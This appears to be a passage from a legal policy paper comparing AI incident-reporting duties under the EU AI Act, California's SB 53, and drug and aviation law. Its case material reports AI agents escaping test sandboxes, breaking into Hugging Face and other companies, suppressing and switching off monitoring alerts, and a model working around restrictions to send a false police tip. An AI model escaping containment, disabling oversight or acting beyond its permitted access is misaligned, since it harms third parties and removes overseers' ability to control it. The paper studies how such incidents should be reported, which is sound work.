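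The Commission may have a simpler case over GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one of the two models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI could not easily claim the exemption for that model's part in the attack. Its part was smaller, but copying private data from one company's systems into a public dataset is still a security breach. Oddly, OpenAI would then have had to report the smaller part of the attack but not the main one.

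The German wiki case raises more doubt about whether there was harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights. Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because it had just promised to disclose more, and because signatories of the Code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This explanation is plausible, and it means that one of the first known reports under the new regime may have had more to do with the company's public relations in a difficult month than with what the law requires.

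If the wiki was reportable, timing becomes a problem for OpenAI. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the episode weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September.

### The Commission's inquiries

By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. On 9 October the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

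Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

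The planned case may concern something other than reporting, as Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove any of the four harms in Article 3(49). Article 55 gives this approach some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not cover a prototype it never sold.

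The reporting duty was already in force at the time of the intrusion, but the Commission gained the power to fine only about three weeks later. The Commission would therefore have an easier case for a fine if a report was still missing in August than if it was filed late in July.

### The same events in an aircraft or a drug trial

A European airline in OpenAI's position would have had to report much earlier, provided that an escape from a test environment was on its list of occurrences. If an engineer had noticed the agents' internet access on Friday 29 May, they would have had until 1 June to tell the company, which would have had until 4 June at the latest to tell the authority. If the company's analysis had found a potential risk, preliminary results would have been due by 1 July, more than a week before the agents reached Hugging Face. The person who notices an event must report it,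 so it would not have mattered that the company's leaders did not yet understand it.

American aviation law would have required less, because a manufacturer's duty to report starts only when the company determines that a defect is reportable. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have determined anything comparable in May or June. The engineer could have sent ASRS a confidential report, and NASA might have warned other developers without naming the company.

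An air accident investigator would also have objected to the server rebuild, since airlines must preserve wreckage and recordings. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it cleared the agents' message board as a side effect, before the people in charge understood what the board was. The company evidently kept other records, since it could later date the first message to 12 May.

Under an arrangement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. An air accident investigation authority has a legal right of access and does not need the airline's agreement.

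A drug trial is perhaps the closer comparison, because a model under evaluation, like a drug in trials, is not yet on general sale. Hugging Face, however, was not a participant in the test. The FDA's rules give a trial sponsor 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected reaction after deciding that it qualifies for a report. Under these rules, if OpenAI had decided this on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, and it would also have had to warn every doctor taking part in its trials.

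The agents' behaviour in May was also fairly similar to the worrying laboratory findings that a drug sponsor must report even when nobody has been harmed. But the FDA's deadline starts only when the sponsor decides that a finding must be reported, so it would not have helped if nobody in the company had recognised what the behaviour meant.

The trial rules apply to the same stage of development that Article 2(8) exempts. They exist because an untested product is thought more likely to have unexpected effects than one that millions of people already use. This seems at least as true of a research prototype with its safeguards turned down.

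The analogy also has a drawback, because a reaction counts as unexpected only if the sponsor's documents for the trial's doctors do not already list it. Under the same rule, once a developer had listed sandbox escapes as a known risk of its hacking tests, further escapes of similar severity would no longer need an urgent report.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Neither of his two claims is for a failure to report under SB 53.

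The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that testing without proper safeguards creates risks for companies, public bodies and ordinary people online that outweigh its value to society. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

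All of these allegations are unproven, and no court has ruled on them.

The state's allegation most relevant to reporting is that, by the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators that there were more than 80. The larger figure is the company's own count of cases during testing, not a count of successful attacks. Not disclosing the other 50 or so would not necessarily have broken any law, because SB 53 does not require companies to report a loss of control that injures nobody.

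The state learned the larger figure through an investigation it announced in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI had left detailed questions about the incidents unanswered.

Some of the alleged incidents came after OpenAI had tightened its security. The state says that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an external chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

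According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also refers to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This looks closer to SB 53's deception trigger than the attack on Hugging Face does, because it concerned ordinary internal use rather than a hacking test. Whether it was reportable would again depend on whether the agents deceived anyone and how much the risk increased.

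The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state is also asking for an injunction that would change how the company tests its models, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. These remedies probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

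OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI would continue to share information with the Attorney General. The point about other labs has some merit, since companies that disclose more are easier to sue, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only a third of its incidents.

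### Anthropic's incidents and a proposal to widen SB 53

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Based on the public facts, these intrusions raise the same legal questions as the one at Hugging Face, and the answers are probably the same.

A second disclosure, on 9 October, covered a much wider range of behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

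In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, and the police called that delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The false tip would not have been reportable under either AI law. It injured nobody, so it does not meet SB 53's test for loss of control, and it did not deceive Anthropic. In the EU, a spam message is not one of the listed harms, although the research exemption would have been hard to invoke because Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025. Both laws direct reports to designated authorities, and neither expressly requires a developer to tell the recipients of such a message, so the Philadelphia police would have had no right to hear from Anthropic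 sooner.

In August, OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 that would address part of this. Companies would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to the proposal as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget presents this as a reversal, saying that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047.

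The word "could" in the proposal would extend the law to near misses. Compulsory monitoring would also address the most avoidable failure in July, when OpenAI's own monitors were not running. But the company, as quoted, asks for monitoring without mentioning reporting of what the monitors find, so the legislature would still have to add those findings to the list of critical safety incidents.

The definition also closely follows the Hugging Face attack. It would cover the three companies that Claude broke into. It would probably not cover the German wiki, where the agents took nothing confidential, or a false tip sent through a form that anyone can fill in.

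## What must be reported and how fast, compared

The Hugging Face intrusion was hard to classify because the duty to report under both AI laws depends mainly on whether harm has already happened. Under drug law, the duty depends on whether someone became ill after taking a medicine, and under aviation law, on whether an aircraft was in danger. The laws also differ in how certain a company must be about the cause and in when its deadline starts.

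| Regime | Trigger | Is suspicion of a cause enough? | Do near misses count? | Deadline runs from | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, drug on sale | Serious and unexpected event after use of the drug | Yes, and even suspicion is unnecessary | No | Company's first receipt of the information | 15 calendar days | 15 days after new information |
| US, drug in trials | Serious and unexpected suspected reaction, or worrying laboratory finding | Yes, with some evidence | Laboratory findings do | First receipt if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise the sponsor's decision that the case qualifies | 7 or 15 calendar days | As soon as new information is available |
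| EU, drug on sale | Suspected reaction | Yes | No | Day on which the company learns of the event | 15 days if serious, 90 if not | Same limits for significant new information |
| EU, medical device | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | Yes | Yes | Manufacturer's awareness | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | Final report after the investigation |
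| US aviation, operators | Accident or listed incident | Cause is irrelevant | Only those on the list | The event | Immediately | Written report within 10 days of an accident |
| US aviation, manufacturers | Defect that has caused, or could cause, a listed occurrence | No, the company must determine it | Yes, if the company finds that the defect could cause one | Company's determination | 24 hours | Results, if the investigation finds the product unsafe |
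| EU aviation | Listed occurrence | Cause is irrelevant | Yes | Awareness, first the individual's and then the employer's | 72 hours each | 30 days for preliminary results, in principle three months for final ones |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | One of four kinds of harm | Yes, if a link is reasonably likely, and for a death any suspicion | No | Finding of a likely link, with an outer limit from awareness | Immediately, and at most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Complete report, with no date set |
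| AI Act, most capable models, under the Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, if reasonably likely | Only through updates to the Model Report | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every four weeks, then 60 days after resolution |
| California (and New York from 2027) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Not specified | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Discovery (New York: determination) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life (New York: 72 hours) | None required in California |

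Medical devices belong in the comparison because much hospital AI is legally a device, and because Article 73 of the AI Act closely resembles the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Both set reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days and allow an incomplete first report. Unlike the AI Act, the device rules also cover incidents that might have led to death or serious harm. If software misreads a scan and a radiologist catches the error in time, the maker may still have to report it, but nobody has to report a similar error by a tool that ranks emergency calls if a dispatcher catches it.

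### Suspicion, danger and harm

A drug regulator can easily learn that a patient died but not why, because people who take medicines are often already ill. Reports under drug law are therefore based on suspicion, and people who can compare thousands of cases judge the cause. Crashes are too rare to learn much from on their own, but a flight crew knows at once when two aircraft have come too close, so reports under aviation law cover dangerous events as well as crashes. In both industries, the people who report usually need to know only what they can observe.

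Most AI reporting triggers require more, namely that harm has happened and that the provider has some reason to think its system contributed. Both are hard for the provider to detect. For example, a job applicant rejected by software seldom learns that software was involved, and the provider seldom learns what happened to the applicant.

European law sometimes requires reports of potential harm, although the AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider should file an initial report if it cannot tell within two days whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible, so the possibility of a listed harm is enough in that case. The draft also describes two related laws that go further. NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption to a service, and the CER directive covers those that could significantly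 disrupt an essential service. EU lawmakers have therefore already accepted potential harm as a reporting trigger for power companies and hospitals.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government, according to Wei and Heim. The duty to report therefore depends on what a system produced rather than on what happened to anyone afterwards.

### Four events on the calendar

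Suppose a company starts selling an AI triage tool in January 2028, when the EU's high-risk rules will apply to new systems of this kind. On Monday 5 June, the tool gives low priority to a man with a torn aorta at one hospital. Doctors see him six hours later than they otherwise would have, and he dies the next day. On 15 June a hospital review links the delay to the tool's ranking, and on 16 June the hospital tells the company.

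The company now has grounds to suspect a link to a death, so it must report at once, and by 26 June at the latest. Article 73 of the AI Act applies in full only if the tool is not a medical device, and triage software usually is one. If the tool is a medical device, the company reports the death under the device rules, which set the same deadline unless they change before then. It would still have to report discrimination under the AI Act. If the company learned on 3 July that in many hospitals the tool had ranked women below men with the same symptoms, it would have until 18 July to report that separately, or until 5 July if this was a widespread infringement.

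If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company may also have to report. Under the Code of Practice, it would have until 30 June if it learned on 20 June that its model was involved. SB 53 would not require a report to California, because the death fits none of the law's four kinds of incident.

Suppose the man had been taking an arthritis drug, and on 16 June his doctor told the manufacturer that it might have caused his death. The company would have until 1 July to report in the EU, and until the same day in the United States if the label did not list the reaction. The AI deadline for reporting a death is five days shorter than the drug deadline.

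The drug case is still much more likely to reach an authority, because the doctor can see from the patient's chart which medicines he took. Nobody in the emergency department can tell how long he would have waited under a different ranking, and nobody would have suspected the tool without the review. Doctors already fail to report most drug reactions, and they would probably miss an even larger share of harmful delays.

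When a model's weights are stolen, by contrast, the company knows what happened but no one is hurt. Suppose that on Monday 13 September 2027 a monitoring tool flags a large transfer from the storage that holds a frontier model's weights. On Thursday 16 September the security team confirms that an intruder has copied them. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice has until 21 September to tell the AI Office, but one that has not signed can argue that the theft is not a serious incident. California would not require a report unless someone was later hurt, and very probably neither would New York.

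At 14:00 on the same Monday, two airliners over Europe come too close to each other. Both crews follow their collision warnings and land safely. The crews have until 14:00 on Thursday to report the incident to their airlines. Each airline then has 72 hours to report it to the authority, so the latest an airline can report is 14:00 on Sunday 19 September.

| Event | Company learns of it | Latest report in the EU | Latest report in the US |
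|---|---|---|---|
| Death after AI triage | 16 June 2028 | 26 June | None under the state AI laws |
| Suspected drug death | 16 June 2028 | 1 July | 1 July, if unexpected |
| Stolen weights, no one hurt | 16 September 2027 | 21 September, under the Code | None under the state AI laws |
| Near collision, no one hurt | 13 to 16 September 2027 | 19 September | Immediately, if the risk was substantial |

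### When the deadline starts

A reporting deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. Suppose a company hears on day 0 that its product may have caused serious harm, and its engineers prove on day 49 that it did.

An American drug maker would have to report by day 15. An aircraft manufacturer has one day to report after determining that it has a reportable defect, so if it made that determination only on day 49, its deadline would be day 50, five weeks after the drug maker's. An AI developer that waited for proof before making its determination would have until day 52 under New York's 72-hour limit.

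"Established a causal link" is the latest of the possible starting points. It suits a company that wants to be sure before it reports, but proof may take especially long in AI, because a model can give different answers to the same question and several companies may have contributed to the product. Article 73 avoids this problem by setting an outer limit. If a provider becomes aware of an incident on day A and establishes a reasonably likely link on day L, the report is due on the earlier of L and A + 15.

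The word "discovered" in SB 53 could mean almost any point in between. In the example, California's deadline would fall on day 15 if discovery means when the company first heard of the incident, and on day 64 if it means when the engineers finished. The state's November recommendations would cut the limit from 15 days to 48 hours, bringing both dates forward by 13 days. Defining discovery as the point when the company first has credible information would bring the later date forward by 49 days.

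"Aware" is the best of the three for an authority that wants early notice, but it leaves open whose awareness counts. European drug guidance counts any employee, including sales staff. No comparable rule exists for AI, where the first sign of an incident may come from an automated monitor that flags thousands of events, most of them harmless. Starting the reporting period at every alert would be unreasonable, but it could start when a person has looked at the alert and thinks it may be a real incident. The company would still have time to find out more.

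A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also favours companies that receive few complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency. The developer of an AI model is often as far from consumers as a manufacturer is, or further, so its deadline may start long after the company running a chatbot on that model has received the complaint.

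### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to give governments a common vocabulary for AI incidents. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. They separate actual harm from potential harm and grade each by severity:

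- An AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. The harm can be indirect, and more than one system can be involved.
- A serious AI incident leads to a graver version of one of these harms, such as a death.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.
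- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident, and a serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

The OECD counts near misses as hazards. If a nurse had noticed the triage tool's error in time, the event would have been a serious AI hazard, but Article 73 would not have covered it. The theft of the weights is also a serious hazard if theft counts as part of a model's "development, use or malfunction", which is not obvious.

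The OECD's definition of a serious incident is close to the AI Act's because Perset and Aranda aligned it with the draft Act. Unlike limb (c) of the Act, however, it expressly requires violations of rights to be serious. It includes a "series of events", so many small harms can add up to a serious one, and it expressly covers interactions between systems. It would therefore fit the German fuel-pricing algorithms better than the Act does. It also counts harm during development, whereas the Act exempts research. It includes misuse of any kind, whereas the Commission's draft excludes unexpected errors by users.

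This breadth is useful for statistics but would work poorly as a legal trigger for reporting. Perset and Aranda treat damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so a chatbot wrongly calling a restaurant dirty could count as an AI incident. They also accept that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently, which leaves open the hardest question, which incidents are serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identified the same problem in the Act, where authorities will struggle to apply the threshold for serious incidents consistently.

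*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the definitions into a reporting form. It keeps 29 of 88 possible items collected from four existing sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

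The choice of compulsory items is odd for a form used to meet a legal duty. The AI system's name, its developer and the date of the incident are all optional, while a drug report is invalid without the name of the suspect drug. Supporting material is compulsory, though reporters often lack it in the first days. None of the 29 items records when the reporter became aware of the incident. Researchers used that kind of date to measure how late drug makers' reports were. The OECD designed the form for anyone to use, and Perset and colleagues suggest that others adapt it, so a regulator could easily add the missing date.

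### The case for reporting AI near misses

In 2023 Kris Shrishak proposed that AI companies share near misses through a voluntary system like the FAA's. California's November recommendations would go further by requiring frontier developers to report any loss of control.

The argument for reporting near misses is that serious accidents are too rare and too harmful to be the main source of lessons. Wei and Heim cite research which found that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. Without a reporting system, most AI near misses stay inside the company. The public databases rely largely on newspapers, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and newspapers rarely hear about near misses.

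OpenAI's record is probably the best evidence for a duty to report AI incidents. One of its agents used an internal server to reach the internet in May 2026, more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. If the company had been required to report that event, someone outside it could have asked why the evaluations were continuing, though it is impossible to know whether an authority would have.

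One objection is that people disagree about what counts as one AI failure. If a model gives the same dangerous answer to 10,000 users, for example, that could count as one failure or 10,000. Agarwal and Nene compared two public databases and found only six data fields in common. They also sampled six entries from one database, and three might not be incidents, depending on the definition. One of the three was the publication of scientific papers with introductions written by AI. The OECD calls a near miss a hazard, Wei and Heim call it an incident, and the AI Act has no term for it.

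Aviation avoids a similar problem by listing observable events such as rejected take-offs. A list for AI could include a model reaching a network it was not meant to access, a copy of its weights leaving secure storage, and a model switching off its own monitoring. The list would miss kinds of failure nobody had thought of, and the authority would have to revise it often. For repeated failures, the company could send one report for each underlying fault, with the number of known cases. The Code of Practice already lets providers combine similar incidents.

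Trade secrets are a better objection to publishing reports than to filing them. Wei and Heim warn that the technical details AI developers guard may be essential for learning from an incident, but a first report needs few of them. If an agent leaves its sandbox, the report has to state only that it did and what it reached, which reveals little about how the company trained the model. The authority can ask for more in the few cases that deserve investigation, and drug makers have long given regulators confidential data on such terms. Publication is the harder problem because competitors could often guess who was involved even from an anonymous summary, as with Cal OES's yearly reports.

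The security objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary software. A software company can usually fix a flaw before disclosing it. Wei and Heim point out that AI failures are probabilistic and harder to correct in the model itself, so a method of getting past a model's safeguards may keep working long after someone reports it. A government database of such methods would be a valuable target. The sensible response is to keep the detailed steps out of routine reports. The OECD's form has a separate, optional field for the steps needed to reproduce an incident, and a regulator could tell companies to leave it blank and share the details in person. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since an attacker could still learn from a plain description that something is possible.

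Shrishak's voluntary approach would avoid some of these difficulties, but it depends on companies wanting to take part. Some railway companies left the American close-call scheme because they thought it was ineffective. The FAA runs one of its programmes in partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A short list of compulsory reports for the largest developers, with a voluntary channel for everything else, seems more likely to work.

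### How many reports there would be

Nobody has the numbers needed to test the objection that authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. Any estimate rests on guesses, but it can show which guess affects the result most.

Agarwal and Nene found 905 entries in the larger of their two databases in May 2024. If these accumulated over five years, or about 180 a year, all involved harm, and the press missed nine in ten harmful incidents, there were about 1,800 harmful incidents a year worldwide. If one in ten of those was serious, there were about 180 serious incidents a year. For near misses, the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite implies that about 18 per cent of incidents do harm, while Wei and Heim's highest estimate is 300 near misses for each harmful event.

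| Trigger | Calculation | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, any AI system | 1,800 × 0.1 | 180 |
| Any harm, any AI system | 180 × 10 | 1,800 |
| Any harm or near miss, hospital ratio | 1,800 ÷ 0.18 | 10,000 |
| Any harm or near miss, highest ratio | 1,800 × 301 | About 540,000 |
| Listed near misses, frontier developers only | 10 developers × 80 | 800 |

The last row assumes ten frontier developers with 80 cases a year each, roughly the number that California says OpenAI disclosed to state investigators. OpenAI may not be typical, and better monitoring would reveal more cases.

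The narrow trigger would produce fewer reports than the table suggests, because the AI Act covers only certain uses and models. The wide trigger could produce from 10,000 to more than half a million reports a year, depending entirely on the ratio of near misses to harm. At the roughly $24 NASA spends on each aviation report, that would cost between $240,000 and $13 million a year. Even the upper figure is below the two million or so reports the FDA already receives each year. But far more people use AI now than in 2024, and if harmful incidents had become ten times as common, the upper figure would be 5.4 million, more than the FDA and EMA receive together.

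The objection is therefore serious for a duty that covers every near miss of every AI system. It is weak for a duty limited to frontier developers and a short list of events, because 800 reports a year is about three per working day.

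## Penalties for silence and protection for those who report

The estimate of 800 reports a year assumes that companies report every incident they are required to. But a company can keep quiet about an incident that no one else knows about. Whether it does will depend partly on the penalty for not reporting and partly on how much a report would hurt it.

### The largest fine for one company

If a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, $3 billion of it in the EU, fails to report one event, the penalty it could face depends heavily on its line of business.

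| Regime | Largest fine | Criminal liability | Loss of licence or market |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | No | No |
| EU, most capable AI models | $300 million | No | Commission can request withdrawal |
| EU, high-risk systems under the AI Office | $300 million | No | AI Office can order withdrawal |
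| EU, other high-risk systems | Set by each member state | Possible | National authority can order withdrawal |
| US, drug on sale | Up to twice the gain or the loss | Yes, up to three years in prison | FDA can withdraw approval |
| EU, drug with EU-wide authorisation | $150 million | Depends on the member state | Possible if risks outweigh benefits |
| US aviation | Set per violation | Yes, for intentional concealment | FAA can suspend or revoke certificates |
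| EU aviation | Set by each member state | Depends on the member state | Depends on the member state |

The company earns $1 million in about 53 minutes and $300 million in about 11 days. If it defied an AI Office order, the daily penalty could reach $1.4 million, more than SB 53's maximum for an entire violation. The American drug fine is not capped by turnover. If hiding a side effect brought in $400 million of extra profit, a court could impose an $800 million fine.

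Drug makers and airlines need official permission to do business, so an authority can threaten to take it away. But AI developers need no licence to train or sell a general model. The withdrawal powers in the AI Act are mainly for removing dangerous or unlawful products, and a regulator would struggle to justify using them over a late report.

The AI Act allows member states to impose criminal penalties but doesn't require them to. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union notes that penalties under Article 99(1) may be "of a criminal nature". The passage concerns banned practices such as generating child abuse images, but Article 99(1) covers any infringement, so a country could probably make it a crime not to report a serious incident.

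Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a provider that gives a national authority a misleading answer about its high-risk system risks a fine of 1 per cent of turnover, or $100 million for this company. Oddly, if no authority asks and the provider says nothing, only the member state's own penalty for a missed report applies.

### The reporting decision as a sum

A company that cared only about money would report an incident if

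p × F > R

where *p* is the chance that the authorities discover its silence, *F* is the fine, and *R* is what a report costs in extra liability, bad publicity and regulatory attention. Only the extra liability counts, because victims may sue whether or not the company reports.

Suppose a report would cost the invented company $5 million, made up of $2 million in liability, $2 million in lost business and $1 million in dealing with regulators. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected fine for silence would be $100,000 under SB 53 and $30 million at the EU's 3 per cent ceiling. The company would report in the EU but keep quiet in California, where the fine would be at most $1 million even if discovery were certain.

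However, the ceiling is a poor guide to actual fines. The Commission could have fined Roche up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover but imposed no fine. The table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting costs less than staying silent, including when the fine is one-twentieth of the EU ceiling.

| Expected fine | If a report costs $5 million | If a report costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum, $1 million | Never | 20% |
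| EU ceiling, $300 million | 1.7% | 0.07% |
| A twentieth of the EU ceiling, $15 million | 33% | 1.3% |

Making a report 25 times cheaper has the same effect on this choice as making the fine 25 times larger. This is a good argument for SB 53's confidentiality, which removes much of the cost of publicity. If a report cost only a few days of lawyers' time, a fine of $1 million would start to affect the choice.

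All these figures are invented, and the calculation omits several factors that could reverse its result. The largest is probably the cost of exposure beyond the fine. If exposure of a cover-up led to a further $50 million in losses from customers and courts, the California threshold would fall from "never" to about 10 per cent, and the fine would supply only a fiftieth of the deterrent.

The chance of discovery also varies with the kind of incident. An outside victim may notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did. When a model deceives its developer inside the company, there is no outside victim to notice, so a developer that doesn't report is least likely to be caught in the one case where SB 53 requires a report even if no harm occurred.

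Legal doubt makes the fine an even weaker deterrent. If the company's lawyers think there is only a 50% chance that a court would find the event reportable, every percentage in the table doubles. The AI Act and SB 53 both leave a lot of room for such doubt.

The sum also treats the company as one person. An executive at a drug maker may fear prison, while an executive at an AI developer in California faces no personal penalty under SB 53. The sum leaves out the lessons other developers could draw from a report, because the company gains nothing from them, and that omission is a large part of the reason for a legal duty to report.

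Many companies obey the law without weighing the penalty for silence against its benefits, and some do more than the law requires. OpenAI, for example, seems to have reported the German wiki incident to the EU though it was not clearly required to.

### How far a report can hurt its author

American drug law tries to encourage reporting by providing that a report is not necessarily an admission. The FDA included this disclaimer in its rule because it recognised that companies might hold back for fear of prosecution or lawsuits, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2013). Congress later put similar wording into statute. US Code's *Safety report disclaimers* (2021) applies it to safety reports on drugs, foods, medical devices, dietary supplements and cosmetics.

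The disclaimer lets a company deny that its drug caused a death, but a patient's lawyer can still use the report to show when the company first heard of the death.

Aviation gives individuals much stronger protection. NASA removes names from ASRS reports, and European law bars the use of a report in disciplinary proceedings against the person who made it. Companies get less protection, since the American rule that requires manufacturers to report defects to the FAA does not bar the agency from acting on those reports.

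SB 53 has neither a disclaimer nor a limit on use, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The act requires the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer might have to write that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. Cal OES may pass the report to other state agencies, and nothing in the act stops the Attorney General from using it in a lawsuit.

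The exemption from public records requests keeps the report from journalists and competitors. But it is not a rule of evidence, so a court could probably order the company to give its copy to someone suing it. California could copy the disclaimer used in drug-safety reporting with almost no effect on enforcement.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, an incident report about a model is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office may still open a case because of it. For systems built on a provider's own model, Article 75a lets the AI Office use the information it collects through supervision only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Office could still fine the provider under the Act, and the limit may not cover incident reports, which companies file under a different article.

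Reports about other high-risk systems can reach more authorities. The equality bodies that hear of fundamental rights infringements may have their own powers against the company. Each year, national market surveillance authorities must also tell competition authorities about any findings that might be relevant to their work.

A company gets some credit for coming forward. When authorities set a fine under Article 99, they consider how they learned of the infringement, including whether the company notified them. They decide how much to reduce the fine, so a company cannot count on a reduction when it decides whether to report.

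In other industries, people often do not report incidents because they fear legal consequences. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. Those answers may not predict what physicians would do, and they may not apply to companies. Wei and Heim also warn that companies may keep fewer documents if they expect them to be used in court, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

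### Aviation-style protection for AI

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can file a report with NASA and usually avoid a penalty. An engineer at an AI company who misconfigures a sandbox and later finds that an agent has been using the internet has no comparable protection. Whistleblower laws protect people who report their employer's wrongdoing, and this engineer would be reporting their own mistake.

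The case for protecting such people is strong, because they are often the first to know and their mistakes are mostly honest. Danish air traffic controllers filed far more reports once the law protected them. Wei and Heim also find general agreement in the literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses, because nobody was harmed.

The argument for protecting companies is that it makes reporting less risky, and the table above suggests this could matter more than a modest increase in fines. A developer that did not fear the Attorney General or its competitors might describe a failure in enough detail for others to learn from it.

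The argument for immunity is much weaker for a few very large firms than for pilots. A pilot's slip usually lasts seconds, but a company's incident often follows from choices about money and time, such as running a test while its monitoring tools are off. Immunity for those choices would remove one of the few reasons to avoid them. With perhaps ten companies under the law, immunity for every company that reports could also cover the whole industry. A company that expected to be exposed could file a report the day before to claim immunity.

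AI also lacks the labour unions that help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim worry that copying the FAA's close cooperation with airlines in AI could lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A large developer in California would gain little from immunity to fines, because the liability it fears comes from injured people's claims. Immunity from those claims would deny victims compensation from the developer in order to encourage reporting.

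A sensible compromise would protect individual staff much as aviation does, except in cases of recklessness or cover-ups. Companies could be protected from fines only for near misses they report on time, and never from victims' claims.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They are also protected if they disclose a violation of the act, such as the company's failure to report an incident as required. Employees don't need proof, but they must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists.

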